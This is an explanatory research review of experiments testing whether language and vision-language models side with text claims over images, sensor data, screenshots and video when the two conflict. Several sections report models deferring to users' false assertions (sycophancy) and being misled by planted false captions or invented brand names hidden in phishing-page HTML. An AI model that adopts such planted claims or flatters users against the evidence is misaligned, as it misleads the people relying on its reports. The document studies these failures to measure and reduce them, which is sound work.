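# Whether language models trust what they are told over what they observe

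## Testimony and observation as inputs to a language model

A large language model is a program that predicts how a text continues, and it is often used to answer questions about material supplied to it. Sometimes that material contains contradictory accounts of the same fact. *Authority Inversion in LLM-Mediated Ubiquitous Systems* (Zhang, Qin and Chen, 2026) gives the example of a smartwatch that records acceleration and rotation indicating walking while its wearer writes that he is sitting at his desk. An application gives both to the model and asks what the wearer is doing. Older software resolved such conflicts with an explicit procedure, in which engineers set the weight of each source or a program learned it from data. How much a language model relies on each source is a result of its training that nobody sets directly, so developers have to run tests to find out.

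Testimony here means a factual claim in the model's context, whether it comes from a user, another agent, a document or a text field in the environment. The context is all the input the model has when it answers. Direct observation means input from which the model can determine a fact for itself, such as an image, a screenshot, a measurement or the result of its own action. A conflict item is a test question for which testimony and observation support different answers, one of which is known to be correct. The text-following rate is the share of conflict items on which the model gives the answer that testimony supports.

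Testimony and observation both reach a language model as tokens, short units that stand for pieces of words, digits and punctuation, in a single sequence. A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, converts a picture into units that go into the same sequence. In the smartwatch test, the sensors contribute a list of entries such as "tBodyAcc-mean()-X: 0.2801" and the wearer contributes an English sentence. A person who watches a man walk and hears him claim to be sitting can tell the observation from the claim because they come through different senses, but the model receives both as tokens. Developers can label a passage as a user's message or a tool's output, and training can teach a model to give those labels weight, but the format itself does not give measurements priority over statements.

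Labels have some effect. In *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2026) gave 27 models assertions attributed either to the user or to a document. In 39 of 54 pairings of model and dataset, the document influenced the answer more than the user did. The difference nearly disappeared when the assertions were better written. With fixed templates, the ratio of user influence to document influence averaged 0.85 on common-sense questions and 0.84 on arithmetic. With assertions that GPT-4o wrote to suit each question, it rose to 0.97 and 0.99, respectively. So a label is one of several cues in the text, and fluent wording can outweigh it.

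### Where the line blurs

Real inputs are harder to classify than the definitions suggest, because sensor logs are also text and can contain different amounts of interpretation. The smartwatch study's test set ranges from raw motion features, through a smart-home log that records the minute a kitchen motion sensor switches on, to lines that give a resting heart rate of 95 beside the wearer's usual 65. The heart-rate lines already name the quantity and supply the comparison. A log that read "activity: walking" would go a step further and count as testimony, because it would state a classifier's conclusion about the wearer. A workable test is whether the model has to draw the conclusion from the input or the input already states it.

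Screen contents are harder to classify as testimony or observation. *A Survey on (M)LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2025) divides the agents that operate computers and phones into those that parse a page's HTML or XML into text and those that work from screenshots. The text version is a machine-readable description of what the screen contains, and may be a web page's document object model or the accessibility tree that a platform provides alongside the display. For an agent that receives nothing else, this text is the only view of the page, and one could fairly call it observation. But it can be wrong about the screen. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do GUI Agents Believe Their Eyes?*, collected tickers, clocks and counters on live websites whose captured structure was out of date within seconds. A tree can also list a button under the wrong name while the screen shows the right one. When a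 screenshot is available to check the text against, the text therefore counts as testimony about the screen. The study treats what a human would see in the pixels as the truth, which is sensible for questions about the display but not for questions about the database behind it.

Language models can give a summary of observations a different weight from the observations themselves, even when both are text and contain the same information. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) compares outcomes written out one by one with a summary of them, and measures the summary's weight as the number of written-out observations that would have the same effect. In models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, a summary had the weight of a few dozen observations whether it reported 8 or 64. In models with 27 to 32 billion, a summary of 64 observations had up to five times the weight of the observations themselves.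 When a reasoning step first wrote the counts into the context, 64 observations had a weight of between 58 and 67 in either form, which is close to correct. The answer then followed the written count even when it was wrong, so a model's own notes can also act as testimony.

### Two neighbouring conflicts

Much of the earlier research on contradictory information studies conflicts between a model's context and its parametric knowledge, meaning what it learned in training. *Accurate but Not Humble* (2026) tests this by first eliciting what the model believes and then supplying evidence that contradicts it. In a second setting, the contradiction arises unprompted, when a tool returns a result that conflicts with the model's prior belief. In both settings, one of the two conflicting pieces of information is stored in the model's weights, whereas in the smartwatch case both are in the context.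 A model could not have learned in training what the man is doing at that moment.

Parametric knowledge still has some influence on the answer. A model that cannot read the observation and has no testimony will still favour some answer, perhaps because people who wear smartwatches are more often sitting than climbing stairs. To measure this default, researchers in the smartwatch study also ask the question with neither source present, and those in the screen study cover the relevant part of the screenshot and withhold the structure.

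A second related phenomenon is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user even when the user is wrong. The usual explanation is approval-seeking. Since the smartwatch wearer is also the user, his case might simply be sycophancy. Changing who makes the claim can help test this. *BASIL* (2025) compares three versions of a problem: one with no opinion, one in which a third party holds a belief, and one in which the user holds it. The shift from the first version to the second is the effect of anyone voicing the belief, and the further shift to the third is the effect of the belief being the user's. *BASIL* measures these shifts in log odds, the logarithm of p/(1−p), on which a move from 50 to 73 per cent counts about as much as one from 73 to 88.

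*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) also varies the support for the claim. In one condition, after the model's first answer, the user names a wrong answer and asks whether the model is sure, without giving a reason. In a second, the model receives a reference note with real evidence, and in a third, the user presents the content of that note as a personal opinion. The experimenters count how often the model abandons a right answer under pressure alone and how often it corrects a wrong answer when given evidence. Both counts are needed because a model that never changed its answer would score perfectly on the first but correct none of its errors.

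Sycophancy and over-trust in testimony may be less distinct than these designs suggest. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) found that models also revise their answers in response to claims attributed to outside sources, and do so more when the claims appear better supported. They also found that deference to the user persists when no approval is at stake, and that the internal components that support deference matter for updating in general. They conclude that factual sycophancy is ordinary updating that gives the user's assertion too much weight for the evidence behind it, which would make it a special case of over-trust in testimony.

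Some direct evidence from the sensor conflict suggests that approval is not the main cause. One of the four models in the smartwatch study, Llama-3.1-8B, was a base model without instruction tuning or training on human preferences, yet it sided with the wearer on about nine in ten activity items. As Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, this is weak evidence because it comes from a single base model without a tuned version to compare it with. Li and colleagues compared models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. In the Llama family, the ratio of user influence to document influence fell from 1.19 to 0.85. If post-training mainly taught models to please, one would expect that ratio to rise, although we can't tell from the ratio alone whether the user's absolute influence went up or down.

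### How a conflict experiment works

Most of the experiments on this question are variants of one design with four steps:

1. Show the model the observation alone and ask the question.
2. Show it the testimony alone and ask the same question.
3. Show it both, in conflict.
4. Score whether the answer matches the observation, the testimony or neither.

*When Modalities Conflict* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) formally defines conflict between an image and a text in terms of the model's own reading of each. The two conflict only if the model answers a question differently when given the image alone than when given the text alone. In the paper's example, the image shows a red square and the text says the square is the colour of a morpho butterfly's wings, which are blue. A model that has not learned the colour of the wings would find no contradiction, and its answer from the text alone would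 reveal this.

The result can depend on whether answers that match neither source are counted. The text-following ratio in that study leaves them out, while other researchers divide by all items, as in the definition of the text-following rate given above. In the smartwatch study, Llama-3.1-8B gave the wearer's answer on 7 of the 60 health items, the sensors' answer on 3 and some other answer on 50. Its text-following rate is 12 per cent if all items are counted and 70 per cent if those 50 are left out.

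The results of such tests also depend on which source is right. In the smartwatch study, and in the screen study's main conflict test, the observation is always correct, so a model that ignored every statement would get full marks. Li and colleagues avoid this by using 13 versions of each question, with the assertion true in some and false in others. Their experiment sets assertions against parametric knowledge rather than observations, but the same point applies. When a model's own answer was wrong, it adopted a correct assertion 78 to 90 per cent of the time, averaged over models. When its own answer was right, it resisted a false assertion only 31 to 41 per cent of the time. A test with only false assertions would have missed that the same readiness to accept assertions also helps models correct their mistakes.

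The observation-only step is the indispensable one of the four, because a model could follow the wearer on every item for two different reasons. It may have interpreted the sensor data and set that interpretation aside, or it may have been unable to interpret the numbers and reasonably relied on the only hint it understood. The text-following rate is 100 per cent either way. In the smartwatch study, the models used to test a remedy answered 28.6 to 40.5 per cent of items correctly from the sensor data alone, where guessing among the four options would have given 25 per cent. Near-total agreement with the wearer is therefore weak evidence of trust. Zhang and colleagues accept this when they describe the failure as a limit on encoding numerical data, although their subtitle refers to models that trust users over sensors.

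The screen study provides stronger evidence. Its models read the text on web pages correctly from pixels alone in 85 to 93 per cent of cases, and Zhang and colleagues measure deference only on the items that the model read correctly. They repeat the check with a tight crop of the target, in case the rest of the page had revealed the answer. A model that passes but still reports the wrong value from the page's structure has deferred to the structure despite being able to read the correct value.

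A model can read a source correctly and still be unsure of its answer. In *When Modalities Conflict*, Zhang and colleagues therefore also measure the model's confidence from each source separately, using the entropy of its output, which is near zero when almost all the probability is on one answer and grows as the probability spreads out. Without that measurement, a preference for text may only mean that the pictures were harder to interpret.

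### The same conflict put to preschool children

Developmental psychologists studied conflicts between testimony and observation well before anyone tested language models on them. In *Children's Causal Inferences From Conflicting Testimony and Observations*, Bridgers, Buchsbaum and colleagues (2015) showed four- and five-year-olds a box that lit up and played music when certain blocks were placed on it. An adult told each child that one of two blocks was better at activating the box. She told some children that she had played with the blocks a lot and really knew, and told others that she had no idea and was guessing.

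A baseline group of 32 children then picked a block to try. Another 38 first watched a second, neutral adult test both blocks. The recommended block worked on two of six tries and the other on two of three, and the children had to say which was better. In a second experiment, with 32 new children, the recommended block failed all six times and the other worked all six times.

| What the child had to go on | Chose the recommended block: adult claimed to know | Chose the recommended block: adult was guessing |
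|---|---|---|
| Testimony only | 16 of 16 | 11 of 16 |
| Testimony, then mixed results | 10 of 19 | 2 of 19 |
| Testimony, then one-sided results | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |

When a confident adult contradicted weak data, the children split evenly between the two, but when the data were strong, they all followed the data. When the adult was only guessing, they favored the data whether it was weak or strong. Bridgers and colleagues call this pattern qualitatively similar to Bayesian inference, which is also the basis of the ideal observer, a mathematical model that weighs each source by its reliability. The study had no observation-only group, but the children who heard a guess served nearly the same purpose. Of these, 17 of 19 picked the block that worked more often, so the even split among those who heard the confident adult was not a failure to understand the data.

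The contradiction also made the children trust the adult somewhat less. In the first experiment, she came back with two new blocks and claimed to know about them, regardless of what she had said before. After the mixed results, 21 of 38 children tried the block she recommended, compared with all 16 in the confident baseline group. The proportion was no lower after the one-sided results (22 of 32), so the children seem to have noticed that she had been wrong without keeping track of how wrong.

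## Experiments with images and contradictory text

For a vision-language model, the counterpart of the music box and the adult who recommends a block is a picture with a sentence about it. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Words or Vision*, built a test of this kind that later researchers have re-run and disputed. They took 5,500 questions about everyday photographs, scanned documents, visual maths problems and screenshots of phishing pages, which imitate the websites of known brands. Ten models answered each question with three different texts beside the picture:

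- A matching text contains enough correct information to answer the question without the picture.
- A corrupted text has the same form but supports a wrong answer.
- An irrelevant text is a random passage from Wikipedia.

One question is which green vegetable is on a pizza, and the photograph shows pepper. The matching text mentions green pepper slices, the corrupted text mentions broccoli florets, and the irrelevant text is part of a biography of a Kentucky lawyer. GPT-4o wrote the matching and corrupted texts. For the screenshots, the text was the page's HTML, which the researchers corrupted by adding an invented brand name. They warned the models in the prompt that the text might be wrong. They included matching texts to detect models that reject all text, since a correct hint would not help those models.

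Each model also answered from the picture alone and from the text alone. Deng and colleagues kept only the items on which those two answers differed, then counted how often the answer given with both sources matched the text-only answer (p_text) and how often it matched the picture-only answer (p_image). The text preference ratio is p_text / (p_text + p_image). The ratio leaves out answers that match neither, so it can be higher than the text-following rate.

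### Ten models from 2024

The rates are for ten models from 2024, all of which their makers have since replaced. The table gives the results for eight of them on everyday photographs, in per cent.

| Model | Accuracy, picture alone | Accuracy, corrupted text added | Text preference, matching text | Text preference, corrupted text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 67 | 68 | 50 | 10 |
| GPT-4o | 78 | 71 | 69 | 27 |
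| Qwen2-VL-7B | 86 | 51 | 13 | 29 |
| GPT-4o mini | 70 | 52 | 89 | 52 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 76 | 49 | 88 | 59 |
| Phi-3.5 | 76 | 35 | 80 | 74 |
| Claude Haiku | 50 | 26 | 87 | 83 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 79 | 29 | 86 | 86 |

LLaVA-NeXT-7B is the clearest case of what Deng and colleagues call "blind faith in text". It could answer most of the questions from the photographs, yet adding one false sentence lowered its accuracy by 50 points, and it preferred the text equally often whether the text was right or wrong. Claude Haiku preferred the text at almost the same rates, but it read only half of the photographs correctly without it, so it had more reason to rely on the text. On other material, Claude Haiku relied on the text more where it read the images less accurately. It preferred the corrupted text in 77 per cent of conflicts on maths problems, where it scored 41 per cent from the picture alone,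 and in 6 per cent on the screenshots, where it scored 84 per cent. LLaVA-NeXT-7B showed no such pattern across photographs, documents and maths. It preferred the text in 84 to 88 per cent of conflicts, while its accuracy from the picture alone ranged from 36 to 79 per cent.

For both GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet, the ratio is about 40 points lower with corrupted text than with matching text. This gap may be a sign that the models check the text against the picture, but a model that merely relied on text whenever it was unsure of the picture would show a gap too. When the text is correct, the picture-only and text-only answers differ mostly because the model misread the picture, so its view of the picture was weakest on these items. This probably explains some of the gap.

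Qwen2-VL-7B has the opposite gap, with ratios of 13 per cent for matching text and 29 per cent for corrupted text. Deng and colleagues take this as evidence that it distinguishes poorly between good and bad text. Its low ratios are also misleading, because corrupted text lowered its accuracy by 35 points, more than a ratio of 29 per cent would suggest. Many of its answers probably matched neither source, since the scoring requires an exact match, and the ratio excludes those answers.

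The open-weight models followed corrupted text more than the best proprietary ones did, although several of them read the photographs better. The difference was larger on the documents, where LLaVA-NeXT-7B fell from 54 to 10 per cent and Claude Sonnet from 87 to 85. Only the two large proprietary models resisted the corrupted text. Claude Haiku, a smaller proprietary model, had the lowest accuracy of all ten on photographs with corrupted text, and GPT-4o mini did about as well as Molmo. The prompt warned of errors in the text, so part of the two large models' advantage may be that they followed the warning more closely.

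A phishing page can hide an invented brand name in its HTML to mislead a detector that uses the HTML and a screenshot to identify the company being imitated. With the invented name added, Molmo's accuracy fell from 87 to 41 per cent, while that of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet did not fall. This conflict was easier to resolve than the others because the rest of the HTML could still contain the true name and the prompt told the model to treat the screenshot as the primary source.

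### What raises and lowers the preference

Deng and colleagues then varied five factors, mostly in tests with the photographs. Changing the instructions had little effect. When they replaced "focus on the text" with "focus on the image", the average text preference of Qwen2-VL-7B fell from 16.8 to 14.2 per cent.

Preference for corrupted text fell from 86 per cent in the version of LLaVA-NeXT with 7 billion parameters to 74 per cent in the 13-billion version and 68 per cent in the 34-billion version. Most of the improvement in distinguishing matching text from corrupted text came between 7 and 13 billion. From 13 to 34 billion, preference for matching text fell by about as much as preference for corrupted text, so the largest model relied less on text in general but was no more selective.

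Random Wikipedia passages had little influence on answers about photographs. To test whether apparent relevance mattered, the researchers used a search algorithm that ranks passages by the words they share with the question. The top-ranked passage still had nothing to do with the picture, but Molmo now followed the text in over 10 per cent of conflicts. This is a practical concern for systems that retrieve documents the same way and pass them to a model with an image.

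The fourth factor was certainty, which the researchers computed separately for each source as the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the words of its answer. They then sorted the items into three levels of certainty for each source. Models followed the text when they were certain of the text and uncertain of the picture, and followed the picture in the reverse case. When they were uncertain of both, they often gave an answer that matched neither. Certainty about the picture therefore affected even the models with "blind faith". *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (Barua, Mahowald and Rudman, 2026) uses a Bayesian model of these preferences to argue that a vision-language model can follow text on most items and still give a picture more weight than a text of equal strength.

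Deng and colleagues suggest the training data as a possible cause. For a model trained on N examples of pure text and M examples that combine text and images, they derive an upper bound on the expected error for each kind of input. Both bounds include a penalty for how much the two kinds of data pull the model in different directions. This penalty is multiplied by N/(N+M) for combined inputs and by M/(N+M) for pure text. Since N is usually far larger than M, nearly all of the penalty falls on inputs with images. The argument is suggestive at best, because a higher upper bound doesn't mean the error itself is higher, and a model that does worse with images won't necessarily follow the text when the two conflict.

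The fifth factor was order. Deng and colleagues found that Phi-3.5 followed the text more when the text came before the picture, but a later study reversed this result. In *Same Evidence, Different Judgments*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) noticed that the text block that swapped places with the picture also contained the task instructions and the warning about errors. They first reproduced the finding with another model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, whose accuracy fell from 42.6 to 28.9 per cent when the picture was moved to the end under the original layout. Then they kept the instructions and the warning at the front in both versions. On 807 questions that the model could answer from either source alone, moving the picture to the end lowered accuracy by 28.6 points under the original layout and raised it by 9.5 points under the corrected one.

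The main experiment used six models of 3 to 12 billion parameters. Three took pictures and three took speech recordings. In all twelve combinations of model and dataset, the model agreed with the picture or recording more often when that input came last, by 10 to 28 points. Unrelated text produced much smaller shifts, some in the opposite direction. The prompt instructed the models to answer from the picture or recording, and adding an instruction to side with the image if the two conflicted did not remove the effect of order.

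Qwen2-Audio correctly interpreted 89 per cent of one set of spoken commands, but when a contradictory description followed the recording, it gave the recording's answer only 6 per cent of the time. Even when the recording came last, it did so only 31 per cent of the time. The rate at which a model follows text therefore depends on the prompt's layout as well as the model, so comparing studies that arranged their prompts differently can be misleading.

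### Strange pictures and plausible sentences

Lai and Huang (2026), in *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?*, tested newer models on 499 images that contradict common sense, such as one of somebody putting salt in coffee, and 499 ordinary photographs for comparison. Gemini 3 Flash wrote a question for each image, along with a true sentence, a false one and an irrelevant one. For the strange images, the false sentence describes what one would normally expect, such as sugar in the coffee. For the ordinary photographs, the false sentence contradicts both the picture and common sense.

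Lai and Huang scored each answer twice, in separate calls to GPT-4o mini. The first call received the correct answer and gave full credit, half credit for admitted uncertainty, or no credit. The second received the false sentence but not the correct answer, and checked whether the response contained the sentence's main claim. The scores need separate judges because neither follows from the other. A wrong answer may come from misreading the picture rather than from the text, and a response may repeat part of the false sentence but still identify what the picture shows. Withholding the correct answer also keeps the second judge's verdict from depending on whether the response was right. Lai and Huang call a response sycophantic only if it adopts the false claim and gets no credit for correctness.

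The table shows the percentage results on the strange images. When the false sentence was present, the prompt included an instruction to prioritize the image if the two conflicted.

| Model | Accuracy, picture alone | Accuracy, false sentence added | Adopts the false claim | Adopts it and is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 26.3 | 7.9 | 92.0 | 89.0 |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 35.7 | 41.7 | 54.3 | 48.5 |
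| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.6 | 52.3 | 54.0 | 37.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.3 | 66.7 | 29.3 | 20.8 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 36.1 | 49.3 | 23.0 | 16.4 |
| Qwen3-Instruct | 56.2 | 77.8 | 14.2 | 10.4 |

GPT-5.1 adopted the false claim far more often than the other five models, but its figure should be heavily discounted. Five of the six models did better with the false sentence than without it, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved by almost 44 points, which is odd if the sentence misled them. This is probably because the questions were deliberately worded to ask what one would typically find in such a scene. One asks which utensil people typically use to eat soup. The picture shows a fork, so the benchmark counts only "fork" as correct, even though "spoon" answers the question as written. The prompt for the picture alone didn't tell the models to put the image ahead of common sense, whereas the prompt with the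 false sentence came close to doing so. Consistent with this explanation, GPT-5.1's score rose from 7.9 to 50.5 per cent when the prompt stated that the question was about this specific image and that the context might be misleading.

The false sentences also agree with common sense, so the second judge can't tell whether a model took "sugar" from the sentence or would have said it anyway. GPT-5.1 already missed most of the strange images without any text, so its 18-point drop when the sentence was added is a better measure of the sentence's influence than the 92 per cent.

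The ordinary photographs give a cleaner result because common sense doesn't support the false sentence. Lai and Huang report that GPT-5.1 scored 64.0 per cent on these without text and 39.1 per cent with the false sentence. They also tested weaker versions written by Gemini. Accuracy was 64.1 per cent with a hedged sentence that only compared the scene to the false one, and 62.5 per cent with a plain but less detailed sentence. Only the original sentences lowered accuracy substantially. They were longer and more specific, and often made a direct assertion about the image. Because these properties changed together, the experiment doesn't show which mattered.

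Which model wrote the false sentence made an even larger difference. When GPT-4o rewrote the false sentences for 100 of the strange images, GPT-5.1 scored 68.0 per cent on them, compared with 7.9 per cent on the full set with Gemini's sentences. The three other models tested also scored higher than on the full set, at 84 to 89 per cent. Lai and Huang did not use people or a second model to check that the correct answers were visible in the pictures, so it's hard to say how much of the remaining error comes from flaws in the test. Their results do support the modest conclusion that a confident, detailed false sentence can override a picture for a fairly recent model, and that small changes in the sentence can decide whether it does.

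### A false caption inside the video

In the tests described so far, the person who asks the question also supplies the text, so a model might follow the text because it takes it for the questioner's opinion or part of the instructions. *VisualTrust* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) removes this possibility by putting the claim inside the video that the model has to judge. Its 5,063 test cases use short and long videos, many of the kind that people post with a caption across the screen. Each case has a multiple-choice question and three versions of one video: without a caption, with an accurate caption, and with a misleading caption that differs from the accurate one in a single fact.

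In one video, a man in a green shirt lifts a large shellfish onto a grill with tongs, but a misleading caption credits a woman in white. The question asks who moved the shellfish and does not mention the caption. The user never claims that it was the woman or doubts the model's answer, so the model can't be agreeing with the user or yielding to pressure. The design also rules out a simple preference for typed text over images, because the caption reaches the model as pixels in the same frames as the man.

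Zhu and colleagues use "the trap" to mean the answer that the misleading caption supports. Their main measure is how often a model switches to the trap on questions it answers correctly without a caption. Using only these questions checks that the model can read the answer from the image. Eleven models averaged 90.1 per cent correct without a caption, 98.5 with an accurate one and 51.9 with a misleading one. Of the answers that were correct without a caption, 42.8 per cent switched to the trap and only 0.6 per cent to another wrong option. If the captions had merely distracted the models or covered something important, the errors would have spread over the remaining options.

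The rate depended strongly on the kind of fact. Models switched about 21 per cent of their correct answers about words and numbers visible in the scene, 65 per cent for comparisons, and 72 per cent for events, such as whether an attempt succeeds or fails. A model can check a clock face in one frame, but whether an attempt succeeded may depend on a few frames near the end, and a model that sees only a sample of frames may miss some of them. Zhu and colleagues did not measure how certain the models were of their original answers, so some of the switching may be reasonable updating from a correct but uncertain judgement, as with the children who had watched mixed results. This explanation is less plausible for the switched answers about words and numbers.

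The models' written reasoning gives some idea of how they justified the switch. Zhu and colleagues sampled 600 pieces of reasoning from three models, half of them from cases in which the model switched. Depending on the model, the reasoning cited the caption as evidence in 75 to 100 per cent of the switched cases, compared with 4 or 5 per cent of the cases in which the model kept its correct answer. The reasoning mentioned a contradiction with the caption in 138 of the 300 switched cases, and explained it away in 119 of those. In one case, Qwen3.5-Plus read 07:05 on a phone whose alarm was ringing, while the caption put the alarm at 07:04. It concluded that the alarm must have started at 07:04 and still been ringing a minute later. Such reasoning may not reflect what determined the answer, but it shows that a model can identify a conflict and still give the caption's answer.

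In a few cases, the model's reasoning suggests a different cause for the error. Gemini 3.5 Flash read "Sandhill" on a revolving door and "Welcome" in the caption, then chose "Welcome" because it guessed that the test's writers had based the question on the on-screen text, not because it believed that word was on the door. Zhu and colleagues had reworded or dropped questions that could refer to the caption, so this ambiguity should account for few of the errors, although they don't estimate how many.

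Correct answers also need cautious interpretation, because a model can reach them without weighing the caption against the image. In tests with wrong captions on still images, *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) found that most errors came from models that took the caption at face value. Many of the correct answers came from models that described the image themselves and never mentioned the caption. This strategy works whenever the caption is wrong, but it would make no use of a correct one.

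### Whether newer models follow text less

No study has run a single test on models from both 2024 and 2026, so the available results can't establish whether models got better or worse. Claude Sonnet preferred the corrupted text in 10 per cent of conflicts in the test of 2024 models, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most resistant model in the video test, switched to the trap on 23 per cent of the questions it had answered correctly. These percentages have different denominators. The earlier test also used still pictures and included a warning, while the video test gave no warning.

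Comparisons within a test are more informative, and they don't suggest that more capable models are automatically more resistant. In the video test, five Qwen3.5 models ranging from 9 to 397 billion parameters all had switching rates between 44 and 48 per cent, so size did not help as it had with the LLaVA-NeXT models. Higher accuracy without a caption did not ensure resistance either. Seed 2.1 Pro answered 93.4 per cent of the questions correctly without a caption and Gemini 3.5 Flash 92.5 per cent, but Seed switched on 46.8 per cent of its correct answers and Gemini on 26.5 per cent. Both Gemini models resisted much better than the other nine, which suggests that Google's training or prompting makes a difference. However, Zhu and colleagues used each maker's recommended way of sampling frames, so the video processing could also explain the advantage.

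That test included no model from OpenAI or Anthropic, and the newest models Lai and Huang tested from those companies, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025. In *SIGNPOST-Bench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models from seven providers, including both companies. The models had to estimate where a photograph was taken. The researchers used an image editor to remove the text on signs and shopfronts, or to replace it with text that fitted the place, was unrelated to it, or pointed to somewhere else. They measured how far each estimate was from the true location and from the false one.

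The misleading signs raised the median error from 282 to 1,347 kilometres. For all 20 models, the estimates moved towards the false location on average, and between 6.5 and 20.1 per cent of them, depending on the model, landed within 50 kilometres of it. Unrelated writing added 959 kilometres to the average error compared with photographs without writing, while the misleading signs added 1,577, so much of the added error came from writing disrupting the estimates rather than from models following what the signs said.

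A sign is also better evidence of location than a caption, because it is part of the scene the camera recorded and real signs often indicate where they are. Removing the original writing made all 20 models less accurate. One would expect a careful human guesser to rely somewhat on an altered sign too. Gemini 3.1 Pro was included in both tests. Its estimates landed near the false location in 8 per cent of cases, while its switching rate on the videos was 23 per cent. How easily a model appears to be misled can therefore depend on the task.

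Text-following appears to have persisted into the models of 2026, including some of the most capable, and to vary more between developers than their models' visual ability would predict. Deng and colleagues reduced it by fine-tuning, and Lai and Huang reduced it for most models by having them describe the picture before giving them the text.

### From a wrong answer to a wrong action

In all of these experiments, the model answers one question and the trial ends. The result shows what the model reports about the disputed fact, but not whether it would act on the error. For example, a model that names the wrong brand for a phishing page might not go on to type a password into it. That depends on what else the model checks first, and on whether it treats a login as a reason to check.

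A model answering a single question also lacks options that an agent would have. It can't replay the last two seconds of the video, enlarge the label on a door or ask its user where the caption came from. In the video test it has to choose one of three or four answers, none of which says that the caption and the scene disagree. Some of the models that noticed the contradiction and explained it away might have reported it if the format had allowed it. Lai and Huang give half credit for uncertainty, but they don't test for warnings or requests for clarification either.

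The error could also be worse when a model is carrying out a task than on the test. A direct question draws the model's attention to the disputed fact, so a model asked who moved the shellfish has reason to look at the tongs. An agent that reads a false label while pursuing another goal may never be prompted to check it.

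## How much weight testimony should get

A high text-following rate does not by itself prove that a model trusts testimony too much. Suppose a photograph is so blurred that the colour of a bus is barely visible, and a document describes the bus as green. If such documents are usually right, the document is the better guide. A model that followed the document on every such item would have a text-following rate of 100 per cent without reasoning badly. Basavaraj and Chandel (2026), in *The Illusion of Grounding*, contrast this with a model disregarding a clear image merely because a document contradicts it. Accuracy can fall in both cases, so telling them apart requires a standard for how much weight each source should get.

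Researchers studying human perception faced the same problem, as Barua and colleagues point out. Early experiments set sight against touch or hearing, and psychologists concluded that one sense dominates the other. When later experimenters blurred what people saw, the dominant sense changed with the quality of the evidence. Psychologists then explained both results with the ideal observer model, which gives more weight to more reliable sources.

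### The ideal observer

Take a question with two possible answers: A, which an image supports, and B, which a statement supports. Write I for what the image shows and T for what the statement claims. Bayes' rule gives the probability of A in the light of both:

P(A | I, T) = P(I, T | A) × P(A) / P(I, T)

The formula for B has the same denominator, so dividing one by the other removes it. The derivation then assumes that the two sources are independent once the true answer is fixed, meaning that an error in one makes an error in the other no more likely. P(I, T | A) then equals P(I | A) × P(T | A), and taking logarithms turns the products into a sum:

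ln [P(A | I, T) / P(B | I, T)] = ln [P(I | A) / P(I | B)] + ln [P(T | A) / P(T | B)] + ln [P(A) / P(B)]

The terms for the image and the statement are log-likelihood ratios. Each measures how much more probable that piece of evidence is under A than under B, and is negative if the evidence favours B. The last term is the prior log-odds, which measures how strongly the observer favours A over B before getting any evidence. The observer chooses A if the total is positive and B if it is negative.

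Suppose the image is 90 per cent reliable, whichever answer is true. An image that appears to show A is nine times as probable under A as under B, so it adds ln 9 = 2.20 to the log-odds of A. A contrary statement that is 70 per cent reliable subtracts 0.85. With no prior preference, the total is 1.35, so the model should answer A, with a 79 per cent chance of being right. A model that gives the statement triple weight subtracts 2.54 instead of 0.85 and wrongly answers B. With double weight it would still answer A, so a model can overweight testimony considerably without this affecting its answers to questions like this one.

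A model can also follow the text while giving too much weight to vision. Suppose the image is 70 per cent reliable and the contrary statement is 95 per cent reliable. The statement contributes 2.94 to the log-odds in favour of B. A model that doubles the image's weight raises its contribution from 0.85 to 1.69, which is still less than the statement's. The text-following rate on such items would be 100 per cent, and following the text would be correct. The bias would only lower the model's confidence in B from the 89 per cent it should have to 78 per cent.

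The prior can also determine the conclusion. If the answer shown in the image were correct in only one in five such scenes, the prior log-odds would be −1.39, enough to cancel the total of 1.35 in the example of the 90 per cent image. A model that is uncertain about the picture of salt going into coffee may likewise be giving common sense the right weight.

### Separating the strength of evidence from bias

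Zhang and colleagues took a first step towards separating evidence from bias by using pictures of coloured shapes and varying the difficulty of the image and the text independently. A target shape could be small, partly hidden or surrounded by distractors, and the text could state its colour outright or require several steps of inference. They compared each model's uncertainty about each source with the answer it gave when it had both. All six models followed the text steadily less often as their uncertainty about it rose relative to their uncertainty about the image.

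Zhang and colleagues define the balance point as the difference in uncertainty between text and image at which a model follows each half the time. A model with a balance point of zero has no leaning towards either source. The LLaVA models were neutral or leaned towards text, while the Qwen models leaned towards images and still followed them when the text was somewhat easier. Qwen2-VL followed images more often than Qwen2.5-VL, but mainly because these particular images were easy for it. Qwen2.5-VL had the stronger leaning towards images, so the raw rates ranked the two models in the wrong order.

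A smooth curve doesn't reveal how a model combines the sources. A model that always took the more certain source could produce one, and so could a model that added the two together. Barua and colleagues designed their experiment to distinguish these possibilities. They asked each question four times: with no evidence, with the text alone, with the image alone and with both. Each time, they recorded the log-odds between the answer that the text supports and the answer that the image supports. Subtracting the no-evidence result from each single-source result gives the strength of the evidence from that source. The prediction for both together is then:

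log-odds with both = prior + β_T × text evidence + β_V × image evidence

The weights β_T and β_V are the only two parameters. An ideal observer would give each source a weight of 1. If a model had a β_T of 0.5, a passage would influence it half as much with an image present as without one.

The data came from 2,765 conflicts over scanned documents, everyday photographs and real-world scenes. Barua and colleagues varied the blur of the images and the share of words replaced in the passages, each over six levels starting at zero, which gives 36 combinations. For each model and kind of material, they chose the weights that minimised the squared difference between predicted and observed log-odds, using only the 11 combinations in which at most one source was degraded. They then used those weights to predict the answers to new questions in the other 25 combinations, in which both were degraded.

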